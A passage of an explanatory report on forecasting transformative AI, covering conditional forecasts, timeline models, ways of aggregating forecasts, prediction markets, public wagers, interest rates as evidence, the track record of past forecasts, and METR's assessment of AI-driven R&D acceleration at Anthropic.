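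The panel's main advantage over a single survey is that the same people answer again. When a survey draws a new sample each time, the result may change because different people replied. The institute reports the panel's eighth round in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That round was the first to repeat a question from the opening round, on how AI will affect society by 2040. The tenth round, covered in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt with benefits such as longer lives.

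### Conditional trees

A long-term forecast is more useful to a planner who knows what would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees for this purpose. Experts suggest events in the next few years that would make a long-term outcome, such as a catastrophe by 2100, look more or less likely. For each event, they estimate how likely it is, and how likely the outcome would be if the event happened and if it did not. The event that would change the forecast most becomes the first fork in the tree. The experts then repeat the exercise on each branch, assuming that the event did or did not happen.

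In the panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as a five-year period in which more than one in ten of those living at its start die.

Suppose these are the only two possibilities and rapid progress has a 25% chance. Today's forecast should then be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. At the end of 2030 it will either rise by six percentage points or fall by two, so the average change is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 points. A more dramatic event might raise the forecast from 4% to 20% but have only a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls by only about 0.16 points, so the average change is just 0.32 points. The pace of AI progress is therefore much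 more useful to watch. Even so, delaying a grant to learn the pace is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change which grant the funder makes.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions about policies, because a government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether it can do anything about it. Strategies that change the odds, such as the political campaign in the example of Greenblatt's plans, depend on such conditional estimates. But a conditional forecast doesn't always estimate what a decision would cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who may expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, simply because a weak economy would make voters turn to the opposition. Similarly, catastrophe could be more likely in futures where governments block the release of an AI model, because they would probably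 do that only after seeing something alarming. A funder who overlooked this might conclude that blocking releases is dangerous.

One remedy is to hold the other relevant facts constant. Ten true-or-false facts have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI systems. These systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

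### From guesses to a distribution

Forecasters who use models have to state their assumptions, but different models can give very different results. Grace and colleagues list older models whose median dates for transformative or human-level AI range from 2052, for one that compares computers with the brain, to after 3000, for one that counts the scientific insights still needed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it can replace an AI company's entire programming staff. In the second, AI systems catch up with the best human researchers at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This produces the superhuman AI researcher of the November forecasts. In the third, AI systems improve their own successors, and progress may speed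 up until it approaches the limits of intelligence or may stall for lack of computing power.

For the coding stage, the group originally relied on tests by METR, which measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need for them. The modellers extend the trend in this length to the point they think corresponds to fully automated coding. They then allow for slower growth in computing power, which would delay the date, and for AI speeding up AI research, which would bring it forward. The required task length is a guess, and some people doubt that any finite length would be enough.

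Partly for that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that uses the speed-up AI gives to programmers. A simplified version needs only three numbers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when programmers were 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time moves the date considerably:

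| Assumption changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Programmers are already 4 times as fast | 13 | September 2027 |
| Programmers are only 1.2 times as fast | 33 | May 2029 |
| Full automation means 32 times as fast | 25 | September 2028 |

All the changed figures have some support except the ten months, which are invented. An internal survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average speed-up of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably underestimated the effect. The figure of 32 comes from the full model. The surveys of Anthropic's staff also imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong AI system.

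To get a distribution of dates, the modellers assign probabilities to the inputs. Suppose the gain has a 25% chance of doubling every 3.5 months, a 50% chance of doubling every five, and a 25% chance of doubling every ten, while the other two numbers stay fixed. Full automation of coding then has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 75% chance by the end of 2028. The full model varies many inputs at once, using a method called Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, runs the model, records the date, and repeats with new values. The probability that AI arrives by 2030 is the share of runs in which it does.

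A model's forecast can look more objective than it is. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the output. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The forecast also depends on how the model is structured. The group's earlier version put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032, mostly because the group changed how it modelled the automation of research, not because AI had progressed more slowly than expected.

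By August 2026, the three forecasters were using the same model but still had different median dates for automated coding: November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They have since brought their dates forward, but a funder in August would have had to choose between their judgements as well as trust the model. Lifland and colleagues also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But each method only sets the level of progress at which the model counts coding as automated. The rest of the model is the same, so a mistake there could affect all three results.

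The August forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. If the model gave a 60% chance of arrival by some date, and a funder thought there was a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to delay arrival past that date, the funder's own probability would be 0.8 × 60% = 48%.

### Combining several forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give early arrival a 5%, a 20% and a 60% chance. Their simple average is 28%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which takes three steps:

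1. Divide each probability by its complement to get the odds: 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.
2. Multiply the odds and take the cube root, which gives 0.27.
3. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.27/1.27 = 21%.

In the earlier example, strategy A was better only if early arrival had at least a 39% chance, so the funder would choose B with either figure. The third forecaster alone would recommend A.

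The simple average is the right answer if one of the three forecasters is correct and the funder has no idea which, because each then has a one-in-three chance of being right. The argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. If the forecasters learn something that doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean also doubles, from 0.27 to 0.54. The odds implied by the simple average rise only from 0.40 to 0.65, so the funder would get a different answer by averaging before updating on the news than by averaging afterwards.

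The geometric mean also gives more weight to extreme forecasts, which helps if the people who make them are well informed but is risky if they are merely overconfident. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters say 1% and 10%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the simple average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however large the group. Many respondents in the 2023 survey answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean there without first adjusting the extremes. When he limited all probabilities to between 10% and 90%, the result was roughly the same as the simple average.

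He chose the median instead, though with very little confidence that it was an improvement. The three forecasters' median is 20%, and it would still be 20% if the highest forecast were 99%. This protects against wild answers but can also discard a well-founded warning. The 2023 respondents estimated how likely advanced AI was to have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 9%. A funder who multiplies the probability by the value of preventing such an outcome would get a result almost twice as high using the mean rather than the median.

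The geometric mean has a further drawback for planning with more than two scenarios. Suppose the three forecasters divide their probability between early, middle and late arrival as follows:

| | Early | Middle | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 5% | 35% | 60% | 100% |
| Forecaster 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Forecaster 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Simple average | 28% | 35% | 37% | 100% |
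| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 35% | 32% | 89% |

The figures in the last row add up to only about 89%, so the funder would have to scale them up to 100%, which raises the probability of early arrival from 21% to 24%. The simple average doesn't need this step because it always adds up to 100%.

The choice of forecasters can matter more than the formula used to combine their forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting programs with its professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below them. Metaculus can identify the ten best programs because its questions resolve within months, but nobody yet has a track record on the arrival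 of transformative AI that would show whose forecasts to leave out.

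## Can prediction markets and wagers supply the odds?

Prediction markets rely on the fact that even a forecaster with no track record can lose money by being wrong. On these exchanges, people trade contracts about future events. The simplest contract pays one dollar if an event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. If it costs 40 cents, someone who gives the event a 55% chance expects to gain 15 cents by buying it. Someone who gives the event a 25% chance expects the same gain from buying the opposite contract for 60 cents, because it is worth 75 cents to them. When buyers put in more money than sellers, the price rises until the two sides balance, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

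With a market, the funder also doesn't have to choose an averaging formula or decide whose forecasts to leave out. Confident people stake more and so have more influence on the price, and people who are usually wrong run out of money. But rich people also have more influence, regardless of how much they know.

### Why a price can differ from the probability

If an exchange charges two cents per contract, someone who thinks the true chance is 41% should expect to lose money by buying at 40 cents. Pricing errors smaller than the fee can therefore persist.

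Delayed payment distorts prices more. At 5% interest, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth about 78 cents today, so a trader who thinks an event has an even chance of happening within five years will pay at most 39 cents for either side of the bet. Since the two sides together cost a dollar, this trader buys "yes" below 39 cents, buys "no" when "yes" costs more than 61 cents, and stays out in between. The effect is worse for unlikely events. If nearly everyone agrees that an event has a 2% chance, the "no" contract is worth about 77 cents to them, so they won't bet against the event until "yes" costs more than 23 cents. A few enthusiasts could hold the price at 20 cents for years. An exchange can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on deposits.

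Many contracts on AI also have few traders. By June 2026, 504 people had traded a contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, according to Struct's trading data page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. They had traded $78,000 in total, about $155 per person. The market had only $9,139 of liquidity, so one person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price a lot.

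That contract pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. OpenAI could announce a system that most researchers wouldn't call AGI, or it could build AGI without announcing it. Traders are betting on the announcement, so the price could mislead a funder who read it as the probability of AGI.

Some people also buy contracts as insurance. On 10 October 2026, traders on the exchange Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). An investor with large holdings in chip companies might pay 40 cents for such a contract even if they thought the chance was only 30%, because it would pay out just when their shares fell. The contract's wording matters here too, since a company might postpone one large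 training run but continue smaller ones, which may or may not count as a pause.

### Prices on timing and on the leading company

Polymarket and its rival Kalshi use real money. On Manifold, people trade play money, so they lose little more than their reputation if they are wrong. Manifold has also offered interest-free loans to people who make long bets, which would be expensive with real money. Metaculus users submit probabilities or ranges of dates without trading or staking anything, and the site combines them.

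Real money goes mostly to questions that resolve soon. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on a single OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million, over a hundred times the trading in the AGI contract. It also reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Insiders' bets make a price more accurate, but the outsiders who lose to them may stop trading.

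The unpaid forecasts are therefore more useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. In about July 2026, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. They expected the first "general" system about three years later, in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Both forecasts predate November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues brought their own dates forward.

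Prediction markets offer many prices on which company will lead in AI, but only over short horizons. On 13 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Such prices can reverse within months. In December 2025, Google had a 65% chance of leading at the end of June 2026, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. By that June, Struct showed Anthropic at 85%, which left at most 15% for Google. One reversal doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong. But someone deciding whether to build a community of safety researchers in China needs to know who will lead when AI becomes transformative, and a contract on this month's best model provides little evidence about that.

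A Kalshi contract on the best coding model is narrower still, since it depends on which company tops one column of the LiveBench leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight gave the company a median chance of 35% and put OpenAI slightly ahead, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). If the panel was right, a bet against Anthropic cost about 40 cents and had an expected payout of 65 cents, a return of about 60% in four months. Either the traders knew something the panel didn't, or too few people were trading to correct the price.

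All nine Kalshi contracts pay nothing if a company without a contract wins, and the panel gave that a 9.5% chance. On that estimate, fair prices for the nine would add up to about 90 cents, so scaling them up to total a dollar would overstate every company's chances.

### Markets with a condition attached

A government considering a treaty could use two conditional markets to estimate how the treaty would change the chance of some event, but the estimate can be wrong even about whether the treaty makes the event more or less likely. In the first market, people trade a contract on whether the event will happen if the treaty is signed. If nobody signs it, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. The second market covers the case without a treaty. The estimate is the difference between the two prices.

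In this invented example, the event is a hugely destructive cyberattack by AI systems within five years. Governments are much more likely to sign a treaty if an alarming accident happens first.

| | Accident first | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments sign | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an attack with a treaty | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of an attack without one | 30% | 5% |

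The treaty lowers the danger in both columns. But the overall chance of a treaty is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 20%, and 12 of those 20 points come after an accident. The price in the market with a treaty should therefore be

(0.12 × 20% + 0.08 × 3%) / 0.20 = 13.2%

The same calculation for the market without a treaty gives 7.5%. The treaty seems to raise the risk by nearly six points, because traders treat it as a sign that something has already gone wrong. To find the treaty's effect, the government has to hold the chance of an accident at 20% in both cases. The risk is then 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 3% = 6.4% if governments sign whatever happens, and 10% if they never sign. The treaty therefore prevents more than a third of the attacks, but comparing the two market prices makes it look harmful, even though every trader is perfectly informed and both prices are correct.

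Lotteries can solve this problem for small decisions. A funder with a hundred applications could award a few grants at random, let the markets on those grants stand, and cancel the rest. Winning a grant would then reveal nothing about the applicant. But no government will use a lottery to decide whether to sign a treaty. Conditional markets also give traders less reason to do research, because their bets may be cancelled. In this example, the exchange would return their money four times out of five.

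### Wagers between named people

People can also bet directly with each other and choose their own terms. In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US economic output per person grows by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the two-page record of the terms, defines this claim unusually carefully. Output in some quarter must be at least 15% above the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so the sceptics can't lose because of a rebound from a deep recession, as they easily could have under looser terms. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the growth figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for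 the government's third estimate.

MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 60/(60 + 240) = 20%. We can infer from the bet that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below it, but not by how much. They might believe 25% and 15%, or 90% and 1%, and still accept the same terms.

Even the 20% depends on how much the bettors will value the money when they receive it. They adjust the stakes for inflation, but people who are suddenly much richer benefit less from another dollar. If a dollar is worth half as much to all of them after explosive growth, the prize is worth only as much to them as $120,000 is today, and the break-even chance rises to 60/(60 + 120), or one third. MacAskill would give his winnings to charities that work on AI safety and similar risks, and those charities may have little left to do by the time they receive the money.

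Writing down the terms of a bet can be useful even if the stake is trivial. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Caplan first describes the disagreement loosely. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the economy for better or worse, while Caplan expects this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Caplan then dismisses his own description as "vague poetry" and gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, at least one of several conditions, such as a fourfold rise in world output, has plausibly held for a year. Caplan decides what is plausible, so Karnofsky has to trust Caplan as well as his own forecast.

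A funder can learn from wagers like these that particular people mean what they say. The wagers can't replace a survey, because the bettors are the few people who enjoy public bets, have money to spare and have found an opponent. The growth bet has five participants, and only their reputations guarantee payment.

### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary contract that pays a dollar if AI kills everyone is worth nothing, because no one would be left to collect, so its price will be close to zero however likely extinction is. A bet that AI will make everything almost free could pay out, but the winner would have no use for the money. Unpaid forecasts of extinction, such as the 1% chance that 168 Metaculus users gave it within five years of AGI, have the same scoring problem as those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

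A bet on the end of the world can work if the sceptic pays first. The pessimist can spend the money while it is still useful, and repays it with interest only if the world survives. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms of the bet, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

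The range of acceptable terms is easy to calculate. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $127.63 in five years. Assume that both people value $100 today as much as $127.63 that they are sure to be able to use in five years. If p is someone's credence that money will have become useless by then, the repayment at which they are indifferent is

127.63 / (1 − p)

A pessimist who gives this 50% can promise to repay up to about $255, and a sceptic who gives it 5% needs a promise of at least about $134, so both should accept any amount in between. At $190, the pessimist expects to repay $95 on average, while the sceptic expects to receive about $180.

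The sceptic should also allow for default. A 10% chance that the pessimist forgets, refuses or can't afford to pay raises the minimum from $134 to about $149. The pessimist has to spend the $100 on something worthwhile within the five years, because putting it in a savings account would lose them money if the world survives and gain them nothing if it doesn't.

The original bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. Doubling $100 over 13 years is 5.5% interest a year, and Caplan saw the bet mainly as a prediction that interest rates after inflation would stay below that level. If the alternative were 2% a year, Yudkowsky would expect to come out ahead only if he gave the end of the world at least a 35% chance. But he explained in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong belief. He half-jokingly wanted Caplan's record on humanity's side, because Caplan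 had won all his public bets and Yudkowsky had just lost two large ones.

Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Greg Colbourn later accepted the same doubling from him, with $250 now for $500 in 2030. Colbourn also made a bet of 10,000 euros that runs to the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn expected AGI within five years and gave doom about a 90% chance if it came, while his opponent put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. With beliefs that far apart, almost any terms would suit both, so the terms they chose are little evidence of what either believed. Colbourn argued that only a significant sum would show how serious he was, and $100 is certainly too little to do that.

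Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. The pessimist in the example would do better to borrow from a bank at 5%, and owe only $127.63, than to bet with the sceptic. The wager makes sense only once the pessimist has borrowed as much as banks will lend at that rate.

### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

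Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that if enough people expected money to lose its use, they would try to borrow or stop saving, and interest rates would rise. Inflation-adjusted interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong.

The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), covers both extinction and growth in world output of more than 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the simplest version of the theory,

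real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth rate

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. It doubles to 6% if people expect growth of 5%, and also if growth stays at 2% but they see a 3% yearly chance of extinction. A high rate therefore couldn't tell a funder whether investors expected a triumph or a disaster.

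Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would lower them, while fast growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. A bond trader who bets on higher rates has an advantage over someone who buys a contract on catastrophe. The trader doesn't have to wait for the outcome, and profits as soon as other investors adopt the same view.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to check the link between real interest rates and growth. Higher real rates tended to precede higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results in 89 countries using professional forecasts of inflation. This is decent evidence that the link holds at ordinary growth rates, but none of these countries has grown 30% a year for a decade, so it might not hold at that rate.

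Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. If it produces something entirely new, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years, they may want to save for it. People who fear extinction also may not run up debts, since they would be ruined if they were wrong.

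Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a stronger challenge, a model by Caleb Maresca. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. Safe bonds could become this attractive because workers who expect AI to take their jobs have good reason to save more and avoid risky investments, even if the economy as a whole is booming.

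The newest test, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), tracked yields on US government bonds around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. By the standard theory, the average release either made investors expect slower growth or lowered their yearly probability of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.13 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to evidence that AI was improving. Other news may have contributed, because 15 events are few and yields began to fall before the releases. However, some outsiders had early access to the models, which could explain the early fall.

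Maresca's model suggests the opposite reading, that yields fell because investors had begun to take transformative AI more seriously. Until economists agree on whether expecting transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates, a funder can't use rates to choose between emergency plans and student training.

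## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been, and what do they say now?

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like older predictions that had already failed. This suggests that many people picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. It doesn't show that forecasts are usually too early, because until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Someone who predicted in 1990 that it would arrive in 2060, for example, could not yet have failed.

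Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as test scores and revenue, can be wrong in either direction. In recent years, most have predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Who underestimated AI, and by how much?

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament three years later. Four concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the date of its first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

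Across all subjects, though, neither group was clearly more accurate. People who did well on the short-term questions were also about as worried about extinction as the rest. A funder therefore can't use the scores to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and the experts' 3%.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which checks 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He made several of his as a member of the institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

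| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
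| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so the typical expert, superforecaster or member of the public missed by even more on the two tests in the first rows. The mathematics forecast in the last row comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, whose median answer was off by about 28 years.

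Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The rule is less helpful over longer periods. In the Forethought essay, Ord quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Applying Todd's rule to the later end of that forecast gives a range from the end of 2027 to late 2033.

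Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores, treating an early rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it represents as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

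Todd chose the questions and marked his own answers, so this is not a neutral test. Several of the biggest misses are also in mathematics and programming, where one burst of progress could make many forecasts wrong at once. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

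### A scenario that ran too fast

The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

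The grade depends on the averaging method. The graders first grouped related predictions so that topics with many predictions would not dominate. If they had counted every prediction equally, the February figure would have been 75% for the mean and 84% for the median. The scenario was also too slow in places. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

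In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, the range Lifland and Kokotajlo give. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and November 2028. These calculations leave out both the slowdown that Lifland and Kokotajlo warned might come as growth in computing power and staff slowed, and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development.

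### One team's changing dates

The AI Futures Project explains why whenever it changes its forecasts, so we can see which kinds of evidence led to the changes. While the group was writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, other team members had later medians, and readers should treat the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

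In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to a new model, which forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one did. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling".

Within months, the forecast dates began to move earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. METR had revised its test of how long a coding task AI can complete, and new models had done well on it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the length he thought AI would need to reach, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6,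 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, the lower threshold saves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, so perhaps a third of the change in his median came from his judgement about the task length required.

In August, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly earlier dates and said that better evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply.

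Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Kokotajlo had expected in August that his November forecast would give early arrival a higher probability, he should have given that higher probability in August. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are only weak evidence that the team broke this rule, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The size of the November revision is more informative.

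### What did METR find at Anthropic?

The main cause of that revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

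Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

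When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck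 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even its own staff remain very uncertain. METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

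### From a doubling to a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Speed-ups multiply, so if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its part is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. The same calculation gives very different answers for other figures that METR's findings allow:

| Overall speed-up | AI's part, if its share is 80% | AI's part, if its share is 50% |
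|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which gave the earliest dates, implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

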